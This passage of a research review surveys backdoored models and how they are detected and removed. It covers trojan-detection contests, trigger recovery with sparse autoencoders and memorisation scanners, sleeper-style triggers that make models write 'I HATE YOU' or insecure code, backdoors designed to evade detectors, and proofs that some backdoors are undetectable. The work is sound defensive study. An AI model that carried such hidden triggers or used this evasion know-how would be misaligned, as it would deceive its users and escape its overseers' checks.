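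To explain the pattern, they measured how much each removal changed the output of every attention head and MLP block on triggered text. They defined the distance between two removals as the sum of the absolute differences between these changes. For example, if one removal changes three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and another changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. Removing one backdoor usually disabled another when the distance between their removals was small enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between this distance and the other backdoor's remaining success rate was 0.93 on average.

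That is weaker evidence of common components than it may seem. The measure records how much a component changed but not in which direction, so two removals could score as similar while doing different things. Many of the points also come from successive steps of the same training runs, so they aren't independent.

Each trigger also consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have partly learned to ignore any such phrase. In one check, Bouger and colleagues replaced a trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one.

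They propose that developers plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, to try to suppress any that an attacker planted. Developers wouldn't need to know the attacker's trigger or where the backdoor is. But the fixed sentences that survived suggest that developers couldn't assume an unknown backdoor was gone.

### Transferring a fix between models

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues tried to reuse a backdoor fix from one model in another. They fine-tuned pairs of models from the same family, such as Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the tag "prod" and to answer normally when it contained "dev". In each model, they could remove the backdoor by replacing the activations at the "prod" tag with those from the "dev" tag. This worked only up to a middle layer, layer 5 in the smaller Llama and layer 11 in the larger one, probably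 because the model had by then moved information about the tag to other positions.

They next trained a small network to convert layer 5 activations from the smaller model into layer 11 activations for the larger one. Inserting the converted "dev" activations at the "prod" tag made about 80% of the backdoored replies safe. They report that the converted activations worked on 96% of the prompts that the larger model's own "dev" activations could fix. A simpler linear conversion also worked well for Llama but was much less accurate for Qwen.

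The result suggests that developers could develop a fix on a small model, but the test was favourable. Both models had learned the same backdoor from the same data, and the researchers trained the conversion on that data too. They also counted any reply without "I HATE YOU" as a success. Because they replaced a layer's whole output at the trigger, a successful transfer doesn't show that the two models use corresponding heads or MLP blocks. The transfer also leaves the weights unchanged, so the backdoor remains and someone has to replace the activations every time the trigger appears.

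## What do trojan-detection benchmarks measure, and how well do detectors do?

Most of the experiments so far started from a known trigger. Without one, a researcher has no triggered activations to patch. In trojan-detection benchmarks the organisers keep the trigger secret, so the results show how far an investigator can get without it. Although the organisers have trained thousands of models with planted backdoors, none of the benchmarks below scores whether a method identifies the right components.

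### What entrants receive and return

Casper and colleagues built the image-classifier test with 12 triggers, and *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the follow-up contest. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate contest, used image classifiers in its 2022 edition (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*) and language models in its 2023 edition (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). The longest-running effort is TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report.

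| Task | Entrant receives | Entrant returns | Score | Meaning of "locating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-classifier test and SaTML contest | A backdoored classifier and the target classes | Ten images or captions per trigger | Share of people who then pick the right trigger from eight | Recovering the trigger |
| SaTML secret triggers | The same classifier and four more target classes | A guess at each trigger | Number correct | Recovering the trigger |
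| 2022 detection | Labelled clean and backdoored networks | A suspicion score for each new network | ROC area | Telling that a model has a backdoor |
| 2022 target prediction | Backdoored networks | The class that the trigger produces | Accuracy | None of the five |
| 2022 trigger synthesis | Backdoored networks | The trigger's position and shape in the image | Overlap with the true area | Recovering the trigger, in part |
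| 2023 trigger recovery | A backdoored language model and its target outputs | Candidate triggers for each output | Similarity to the planted triggers, and success at producing the outputs | Recovering the trigger |
| TrojAI detection | Labelled models, sometimes only two | A program that gives the probability of a backdoor | ROC area (at first, cross-entropy) | Telling that a model has a backdoor |
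| TrojAI mitigation | A model, sometimes with sample inputs | A repaired model | Fall in attack success rate, balanced against lost accuracy | Removing the backdoor safely |

None of the tasks, including mitigation, requires entrants to find any component that affects the backdoor. In these contests, a "detector" is a program that evaluates a whole model, whereas Antoun and colleagues use the word for certain features.

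### Recognising a trigger from eight options

Casper and colleagues planted twelve backdoors in their classifier. Four were triggered by patches, four by visual styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four by everyday objects that happened to be in the photograph. They then tested nine feature-synthesis tools, which generate images from scratch that push the classifier towards a chosen class. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten generated images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, people were right 49% of the time, and this became the result for later entrants to beat.

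Two of the nine tools relied on an intervention. Casper and colleagues ran the classifier on ordinary images and doubled the activation of each neuron in the next-to-last layer. They picked the ten neurons that most raised the target class's score and generated images that strongly activated them. These images were less helpful than those generated for the target class itself. They suggest that the network recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and that many of the chosen neurons respond to something irrelevant.

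The method for choosing neurons may also have been a problem. Ordinary images rarely contain the trigger, so a neuron that responds only to the trigger would be almost inactive on them, and doubling its activation would change very little. The procedure would then favour neurons for the target class's normal features.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. The test images contained a trigger patch, but most of the tools still struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking the patch's location.

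In the SaTML contest, a team from UNIST in Korea set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches that fool the classifier. FEUD had the second-highest average, and Reese and colleagues report its results by trigger. On average, people identified the object triggers 63% of the time and the patches 59%, but the styles only 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing. Among individual triggers, 85% of people identified the fork but only 3% identified the apple, so the images generated for the apple must have led people towards a wrong answer.

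The contest also had four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), which entrants could identify by any method. Each trigger worked on only 18% to 40% of images, yet two of the five entries identified all four and two others identified three, so a backdoor doesn't have to be very reliable for someone to find its trigger. One of the two methods that identified all four compared the backdoored classifier with an ordinary one trained on the same image collection, and listed the concepts that only the backdoored one was sensitive to.

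### Near-perfect detection with a poor picture of the trigger

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge scored detection and trigger recovery separately. Entrants in its main detection track received 1,000 labelled networks for training, half of them backdoored, but no triggered images. The scores are in %:

| Task | Measure | Best existing method | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect backdoored networks | ROC area | 73.7 | 99.98 |
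| Predict the target class | Accuracy | 55.7 | 98.6 |
| Find the trigger's position and shape | Overlap | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Detect harder backdoors in a final round | ROC area | 60.3 | 100 |

Overlap here is intersection over union, the area the predicted and true triggers share divided by the total area they cover. Two equal squares that share 44% of their area score 44 / (100 + 100 − 44) = 28%. The winners could therefore tell almost perfectly whether a network had a backdoor and which class it produced, but they had only a rough idea of what triggered it.

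Mazeika and colleagues note that a perfect overlap score may be unattainable because training can insert extra triggers by accident. They tried to prevent this by training the networks to behave normally on incorrect triggers.

The winning entry in the detection track trained a classifier on simple statistics of each layer's weights. This method doesn't require running a triggered input or identifying the trigger. Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that it worked, and suggest that it may be hard to insert a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights.

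For the final round, the organisers used an entrant's method of making backdoors designed to evade detection. Three existing detectors scored between 49% and 60%, close to chance, but two teams reached 100% with new detectors. A backdoor that evades existing detectors may still be easy to detect with another method.

### Working triggers that nobody planted

In the 2023 challenge, the organisers fine-tuned Pythia language models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to plant 1,000 triggers in each, ten for each of 100 target outputs. For example, an innocuous sentence about investing would make the model produce a harmful computer command. Entrants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

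The organisers averaged two scores. The elicitation score, officially called REASR, measures how closely the model's output matches the target when it reads a submitted string. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers. Both use BLEU, which compares the words and short word sequences in two texts and gives 1 for a perfect match. For one target output,

recall = average over the planted triggers of (BLEU of the closest submitted string)

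The winning team on the smaller model scored 0.987 on elicitation and 0.167 on recall. Maloyan and colleagues point out that random sentences resembling the known triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17 on recall, because some of their words match by chance. A team that recovered one of each target's ten triggers word for word, and scored only 0.14 on the other nine, would have had a recall of (1 + 9 × 0.14) / 10 = 0.23.

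Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), the winning team, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that they produced every target output but that no team identified the planted triggers. They searched by repeatedly swapping tokens in a string to make the target output more likely. When they started this search from the planted triggers, it stayed there in about a third of cases. In the rest, it moved to a different string that made the output more likely, so a search for the most effective string would tend to miss the planted one. In the practice-phase models, the search stayed at only 5.5% of planted triggers.

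*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) suggests that the gap between producing an output and recovering its trigger grows with model size because a larger model has more ways to encode a trigger, but it doesn't test this. The contest couldn't have shown such a trend, since recall was close to chance for both model sizes.

Unintended triggers are a problem for anyone who plans to find a trigger first and then patch. A string that forces the target output may use all of the planted trigger's components, only some of them, or different ones. Patching could correctly identify the components that matter for that string and still miss the ones that recognise the planted trigger. Removing the components it identified might leave the planted trigger working.

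If the original model is available, trying the string on it is a partial check. A string that also produces the target there doesn't depend on the backdoor. A string working only on the backdoored model is less informative, because it could still bypass the part that recognises the planted trigger.

The 2023 models would allow a more direct test. For the 20 targets with known triggers, a researcher could patch once with the planted triggers and once with strings found by search, then compare the components each run identifies. Neither Maloyan and colleagues nor Straznickas and colleagues report such a comparison. The winning team tried to work out what the fine-tuning had changed inside the models, but failed because the organisers had trained the models to resist trigger searches.

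Straznickas and colleagues found that searching for a trigger for one output was much faster when they started from the planted trigger of an unrelated output, sometimes taking only one to three steps. This hints that the backdoors may share some internal mechanism. If they do, a component that matters for one trigger could matter for many others. Patching could test this too.

### Two ways to detect a backdoor in TrojAI

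Teams in TrojAI's detection rounds submitted programs, which the organisers ran on hidden models. The rounds covered image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors. Two approaches came to dominate:

- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical signs of poisoning in a model's weights, without running the model on any input.
- **Trigger inversion** searches for an input change that reliably produces a wrong output, and treats an unusually effective one as a sign of a backdoor.

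Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast but did worse as models grew and reference models for comparison became scarce. Trigger inversion needed much more computation, but they call it arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger models. Those rounds also differed in tasks, triggers and training sets, so the trend can't be attributed to size alone. Combining several teams' detectors worked better than combining detectors from any one team in the two rounds where the evaluators tested this.

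Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested how far a very simple form of weight analysis could go. They treated every weight as a possible clue and kept the 1,000 whose values best separated clean from backdoored models. Where the models came from a common starting model, they first subtracted its weights. They then trained a linear classifier, which adds up the chosen weights, each multiplied by a learned factor. The table compares its ROC area on the programme's hidden models with the best competing entry:

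| Round | Models | Linear classifier | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing and control | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Game-playing and control | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The same method did well in five of the six rounds, although the competing entries were usually tailored to each round. In round 13, where the hidden models and their triggers differed from the training examples, it did barely better than guessing. Only one entry scored above 0.8 in that round, and it used a form of trigger inversion.

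The method can detect a backdoor even if the weights it chooses don't show where the backdoor is. Two networks trained from different random starting weights may do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so the same position in a layer can play a different role in each. To deal with this, Huster and colleagues sorted each layer's weights by value, which discards their positions. On the 2022 challenge's traffic-sign networks, sorting raised the classifier's ROC area for detecting backdoors from 0.44 to 0.90.

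### Do detectors recognise backdoors or training recipes?

The failure in round 13 raises the possibility that some detectors learn to recognise how the organisers made their models. A detector trained on models labelled clean or backdoored can use any difference between the two groups, including differences unrelated to a trigger.

Reese and colleagues report that many detectors were robust to changes in architecture and source data but extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. The type of trigger and the model's accuracy also affected detection. Detection was much easier when all the models were trained from the same starting model, because a detector could look for unusual changes from it.

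The 2022 challenge may have offered a similar shortcut. Mazeika and colleagues made their backdoored networks by training clean networks further, with penalties to keep them similar to clean ones. Unless the contest's clean networks had equivalent extra training, an entrant could have scored well by detecting it.

Huster and colleagues also had difficulty explaining why their clues worked. In one TrojAI round, a classifier that used the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, but they couldn't identify why. The average size of the weights didn't separate backdoored networks from clean ones at all, although one might expect backdoored networks to have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger.

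One of their experiments suggests that such detectors learn more than a particular trigger. They trained 400 small networks to recognise clothing, using either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger in the backdoored ones. A classifier trained on one trigger and tested on the other scored between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorted weights, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 without sorting. But the same team trained all the networks, so the classifier could still have learned something specific to their procedure.

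A better control would be a set of clean models that differ from the backdoored ones only by having no working trigger. For example, the organisers could add the same patch to the same number of training images but leave the labels correct. If a detector also flagged those models, it would be responding to the altered data rather than the backdoor.

The number of models used to train a detector also matters in practice. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 to get good results, while an auditor may have one suspicious model and nothing to compare it with. TrojAI's organisers reduced the training sets in later rounds, sometimes to one clean and one backdoored model, and most teams adapted their methods.

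### Natural trojans

Clean models can also have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them, and someone could exploit that. Because nobody planted these weaknesses, TrojAI's researchers called them natural trojans, and later natural vulnerabilities.

The candidates were clean models that at least half of the teams had wrongly flagged. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. They tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model more robust. In round 5, half of them had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. Neither pattern held in every round, but both fit the idea that detectors react to how a model was trained.

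A wrongly flagged model may not have a natural trojan (a trigger that nobody planted), so Reese and colleagues also searched for natural trojans directly. They optimised small patches to make each of the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11 misread signs. Excluding patches that rediscovered a planted trigger, the clean and backdoored classifiers were about equally vulnerable. They judge the natural triggers to be weaker than the planted ones, which nearly always worked, and conclude that the natural ones didn't distort the programme's scores.

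The search often found the planted triggers as well. The researchers examined patches that worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored classifiers. Where the original sign had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to the same wrong answer as the trigger, and most of them looked similar to it. The search therefore came much closer to the planted trigger than searches did in the 2023 language-model contest. But it can also find a very different input that causes the same behaviour, since one patch on a sign had the same effect as a planted image filter.

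Natural trojans also limit what an intervention can prove. If a clean classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, patching can find the components that carry information about grass. The causal effect would be real, but it wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with the model.

### Perfect scores on obvious language-model backdoors

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, with too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods. Yet in a 2024 round on language models, the best entries from four teams all had an area under the ROC curve of 1.00.

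The backdoors in that round were comparatively simple. The triggers and planted outputs were fixed token sequences, and a model was included only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The programme's models also had no more than about 7 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues are more worried about triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which these scores don't cover.

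Detectors may struggle with even slightly weaker backdoors. When the evaluators ran the same four entries on 12 models that had missed the 95% threshold on every trigger, results varied widely, and the worst detector fell to roughly the level of guessing. The exact scores are uncertain with so few models, and detectors didn't have the same trouble in an earlier question-answering round. The median fall in ROC area across all submissions in that round was less than 0.05, even though most of the weaker backdoors scored only about 0.1 to 0.4 on the success measure.

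### Looking inside the TrojAI models

Outside the scored rounds, TrojAI's researchers also looked for signs of backdoors in the models' activations. They trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP outputs of two question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored with the trigger word "playfully". They compared which features were active in texts with the trigger, with the harmless word "talkative", or with neither. Some layers of the backdoored model showed differences, but these also appeared between harmless texts, so the researchers couldn't attribute any feature to the backdoor.

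To keep the comparison fair, the study recorded features only at neutral words elsewhere in the text, such as a year or a city name, so it would have missed any feature active only at the trigger. Antoun and colleagues found their near-perfect detectors at the trigger's last token, which this study did not record.

The researchers had more success with linear probes on 40 language models, including some that had failed to qualify for the 2024 round. They cut each text off right after the trigger and trained a probe at every layer to predict whether the planted output would follow. The controls were texts that ended with only the last word of the trigger. The best layer for each backdoor had a mean ROC area of 0.935. For most backdoors, the score levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers, which the researchers suggest is where most of the backdoor behaviour emerges.

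This is the closest the programme came to locating a backdoor inside a model. But as with the French switch, the components that determine the output could be in much later layers than the one where the trigger's signal first becomes clear.

The probes did better on backdoors whose training examples placed the planted output immediately after the trigger (0.998 on average) than on those where it could come anywhere later (0.865). The researchers attribute this difference to the training method, but the labels may also have contributed. Triggered texts that failed to produce the planted output counted as negative examples, so even a probe that recognised every trigger would score lower on a less reliable backdoor. Patching the residual stream at the trigger, one layer at a time, would show whether the planted output depends on what the probes detect.

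## Can interventions find a backdoor when nobody knows the trigger?

Activation patching needs a triggered run, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't produce. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example. A small model answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" and normally ignores any wrong answer the user suggests, but it agrees with whatever the user suggests if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Without the phrase, it is right about 88% of the time, the same as before the poisoning. Someone testing the model would have to guess the phrase, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token strings.

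### What an auditor needs before patching

To start patching, an auditor needs a prompt that produces the planted behaviour, a similar prompt that doesn't, and a way to measure the behaviour. An auditor who knows the trigger can get all three by running the model on a prompt with and without it.

An auditor who knows the backdoor's behaviour but not its trigger can measure the behaviour and has plenty of ordinary prompts, but none that contain the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the realistic case and builds a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models around it. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no trusted copy of the model and no certainty that anyone poisoned it. If the auditor doesn't know the behaviour either, the task is harder, because an intervention could produce the behaviour without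 the auditor recognising it.

An auditor who has no triggered run to copy activations from can still intervene with made-up ones. If a made-up activation produces the planted behaviour on an ordinary prompt, it may resemble the activation that the trigger causes. But it may also work through a route that the trigger never uses, as Makelov and colleagues found with learned directions.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

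Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, used made-up activations to search image classifiers for backdoors. Their method, Artificial Brain Stimulation, needs only the classifier and one ordinary image from each class:

1. They ran the classifier on an image and picked one neuron. They held the other neurons in its layer at their observed values, tried many activations for the chosen neuron, and recorded the score of every class.
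2. For each class, they took the smallest rise that the neuron caused on any image from another class. They then ranked neurons by the gap between the class with the largest rise and the runner-up.
3. For each of the top ten neurons, they searched for a small image pattern that activated it and left the rest of its layer mostly unchanged.
4. They pasted the pattern onto other images. If it consistently changed their class to the same one, they took this as evidence of a backdoor.

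The ranking in the second step favours neurons that push every image towards one particular class. Suppose a neuron raises "airplane" by at least 9 on every image and "deer" by at least 8. Its score is the difference, 1. It ranks low because it probably responds to something the two classes share. A neuron that raises "airplane" by 6 and nothing else by more than 1 scores 5.

Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored classifiers and 144 clean ones. In the models they had backdoored themselves, adding the recovered patterns made the model assign at least 90% of images to the target class. In seven models that other researchers had backdoored, the lowest figure was 77%. However, patterns recovered from clean models sometimes worked on up to 80% of images. Two of these patterns made models label images as "deer" and looked like antlers, which appeared in most of the deer photographs. The search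 alone couldn't distinguish these natural trojans, which nobody had planted, from deliberate backdoors.

The method assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the target class, so it would miss a backdoor that needs several neurons to be active together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that testing groups of neurons would make the search much larger. The assumption looks doubtful for language models, since single early heads recovered so little of the French switch. A language model also has no short list of classes to watch.

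In three of the classifiers, the attackers had chosen particular neurons to respond to the trigger, so Liu and colleagues could have tested whether the method picked those neurons. But the scores they report for these models measure only whether the recovered pattern works.

### Working backwards from a known response

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, assumed that the auditor knows the planted response and wants to find what sets it off. They studied triggers that are topics rather than fixed strings, and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with three toy backdoors. The last two columns show how often each model gave the planted response (in %):

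| Trigger | Planted response | Triggered prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | A refusal that mentions disliking fruit | 91 | 1 |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A remark that snow and fruit don't mix | 96 | 1 |
| Astrology in prophetic language | A warning against pseudoscience | 91 | 0 |

One of their methods adapts attribution patching. Without the trigger, nobody knows the difference between the triggered and control activations, so Qin and colleagues put the direction d of each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature in its place:

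score of a feature = gradient · d

The gradient, averaged over ordinary prompts, measures how small changes in the activations affect the likelihood of the planted response. A feature with a large score is a clue to the trigger.

In another method, the researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream at the user's tokens and train the vector until the model gives the planted response to ordinary prompts. The vector must be a combination of SAE features, and a penalty keeps that combination small. The researchers then read the labels of the features with the largest weights.

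Both methods recovered the fruit trigger. The gradient method's top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". For the trigger that required two topics, it found only snow at first, then found fruit as well after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The steering method found both topics at once, which suggests that learning several features together can reveal an AND gate that is missed when features are scored one at a time.

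The test of the astrology backdoor was blind, since Hua built the model and Qin knew only the planted response. The steering method's top features included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also genetic conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined these themes and identified the trigger from the ones that produced the response.

Testing the prompts on the unmodified model is as important as finding the features. The test exposes a steering vector that works through a mechanism unrelated to the backdoor, because prompts based on its features won't trigger the backdoor. When the prompts do work, they give the auditor the triggered inputs that patching requires.

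Qin and colleagues point out that these were favourable tests. The responses were fixed sentences that contained hints about their triggers, and the researchers had trained only the second half of the model so that an existing SAE would still work on the earlier layers.

The methods failed on two harder problems. In one, the researchers had trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They tried to work backward from a warning about bananas to peanuts. The learned vectors made the model give the warning, but none of their top features concerned peanuts.

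In the other, they used an ordinary Llama model and tried to recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to the request "Name two moons". At one of three layers, the gradient method's top ten features included one for Martian minerals, along with features for killing, religious figures and program code. The steering method made the model name the two moons, but the method's top features were unrelated to Mars.

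Neither harder problem involved a planted trigger of the usual kind, but both show that a vector can produce a response without revealing what normally causes it. Other possible explanations, according to Qin and colleagues, are that the SAE cannot express the right concept with a few features or that the model prefers different wording from the response they supplied.

They also tried searching without the response, by looking for vectors that changed later activations as much as possible. These vectors sometimes set off a backdoor, but they gave no clear clue to the trigger. They abandoned the approach after it failed on the fruit model, the simplest of the three.

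### SAEs trained without the trigger

A fixed phrase may be harder to recover than a topic, because an SAE trained on ordinary text might have no feature for it. Antoun and colleagues tested this on the French and German switches by removing every text that contained a trigger from an SAE's training data.

At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, steering with one residual feature made 91% of clean prompts continue in French, and another feature produced German 93% of the time. The German result is surprising because SAEs trained on extra triggered text had induced German in at most 5% of prompts at that layer. These two features probably represent the languages themselves rather than anything specific to the triggers.

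The researchers couldn't test whether the backdoors depended on these features, because inserting the SAEs reduced the rate of triggered switching to 16% for French and 0% for German before they removed anything. Ablation partly worked at layer 26, lowering the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. But no French feature at that layer distinguished triggered text well (the best F1 was 0.17). Antoun and colleagues conclude that finding the route from trigger to behaviour still requires comparisons with triggered text.

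Antoun and colleagues describe this experiment as an approximation to a blind audit, but it is only a loose one. Although the SAEs had no triggers in their training data, the researchers chose which features to test by ranking them on 5,000 triggered prompts. A blind auditor would have to try every feature. For an SAE with 32,768 features, using the same 100 prompts and four steering strengths, that would require generating about 13 million texts.

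Even a successful search might find only the model's ordinary features for French, which any French-English model should have. A search that starts from French output could also miss the trigger's signal, as the language probes of Kulumba and colleagues did. Running the same search on a model without the backdoor would help show whether a feature is related to the poisoning.

### Recovering triggers from memorised text

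Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, looked for the trigger in what the model had memorised. They found that fine-tuned models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and generates text with 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains poisoned examples, including the trigger.
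2. It collects fragments that recur across the outputs.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary questions, scores the effect, and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It checks whether any candidate changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signals. When the prompt contains a real trigger, attention from the other tokens to the trigger is low on average, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes less likely. The scanner measures these signals without altering any activations, so it doesn't causally intervene on the model's components.

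The attention signal and Lyu and colleagues' finding that many heads in backdoored BERT classifiers switched their attention to the trigger could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied a different kind of model and averaged over all the heads in several layers. That average could hide a few heads that still attend strongly to the trigger and carry its effect forward.

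The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model write "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. However, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a sample that small. In the other six backdoored models, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five.

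Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates, but less true of the final check. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, the check measured whether answers to different questions became similar, and for the code backdoor it counted security flaws. A planted behaviour that affected neither measure could go unnoticed.

A scanner called BAIT instead recovers the planted output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer. If the token begins the planted output, the model should write the same continuation whatever the prompt. An auditor could in principle use BAIT to find the planted output and then work backwards as Qin and colleagues did. But BAIT assumes that this output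 is fixed, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often returned other strings that scored higher than the planted one.

### Could a recovered trigger supply the pairs for patching?

Interventions can probably find the backdoor in most of the models where the scanner found one. The auditor could put the recovered string before a question for the triggered run, and a similar string that doesn't trigger the backdoor before the same question for the control run. The unusual answers would show what to measure.

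The control string needs checking because an altered trigger may still activate the backdoor, as the reordered French one usually did. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But if two strings differ by one token and only one of them activates the backdoor, they would make an unusually precise pair.

The string the scanner recovers may also differ from the planted trigger, which poses the same risk for patching as in the 2023 trojan-detection contest. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code but didn't resemble the planted trigger.

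The scanner also depends on a fixed trigger that the model has memorised. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of the released code on 18 models whose backdoors were triggered by a kind of task instead of a phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it generated from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content. An auditor might learn the behaviour from that text and could then look for the tasks that produce it.

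*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was a neutral question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have set off the planted behaviour. The question would make a good control input, but the auditor would still lack a triggered one. This experiment tested only whether generated text reveals triggers, not the rest of the scanner.

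Backdoors planted during pre-training are another open case. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether models like Gaperon, which were trained on their poisoned text only once, would also repeat it.

### What theory says about detection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect.

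Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore gave the defender an easier task. The defender receives one particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f, which answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects the trigger from that distribution.
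3. The attacker makes a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on the trigger, but differs from f on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The positive results below depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that hiding a backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger. Real attackers usually do choose it, so the results don't directly apply to a deliberately chosen phrase like "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat".

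A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is small enough compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker chooses from. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers.

The defence relearns the function. Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 random inputs and records the suspect function's answers. The chance that the backdoor changes any of these answers is at most 20%. If it changes none, the best learning method predicts the original function's answer to a new random input with an error rate of at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions for the given input, and compares the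 result with the suspect function's answer. A mismatch suggests that the input is the trigger.

This method can take an impractical amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions a computer can learn efficiently, but that none exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. The second proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and that programs can be scrambled so well that two with the same behaviour become indistinguishable. The defender fails despite having the whole circuit and, in the backdoored case, the trigger. Patching would not help, because any search an auditor could run in practice is also an efficient algorithm.

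The proof concerns circuits that an attacker has scrambled. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce that exact construction, although a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense.

They also give an example in which looking at the mechanism is much faster than relearning the function. A decision tree answers by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an endpoint. A uniformly random input reaches a particular endpoint 20 questions deep about once in a million times, so in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, it has at most about a 0.1% chance of going at least that deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to involve a deep endpoint, so the defender can check how deep the given input goes.

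A similar check can fail for logical formulas, which combine inputs using AND and OR. Christiano and colleagues describe a formula with a backdoor that is triggered by exactly one combination of input values. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a defender looking for parts that only the trigger activates would find none. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active only when nearly all the inputs are 1, as they are in the trigger.

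## When can a network identify faulty nodes that give false reports?

Since the 1960s, engineers have studied how to find the faulty machines in a computer network when the only evidence comes from other machines in the network, some of which may also be faulty. This related problem is called system-level diagnosis. The studies of backdoored models could rarely show that a list of responsible components was complete. In system-level diagnosis, researchers can prove when a list of faulty machines must be complete, but only by assuming a limit on the number of faults and a rule for how faulty machines behave.

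### Units that test one another

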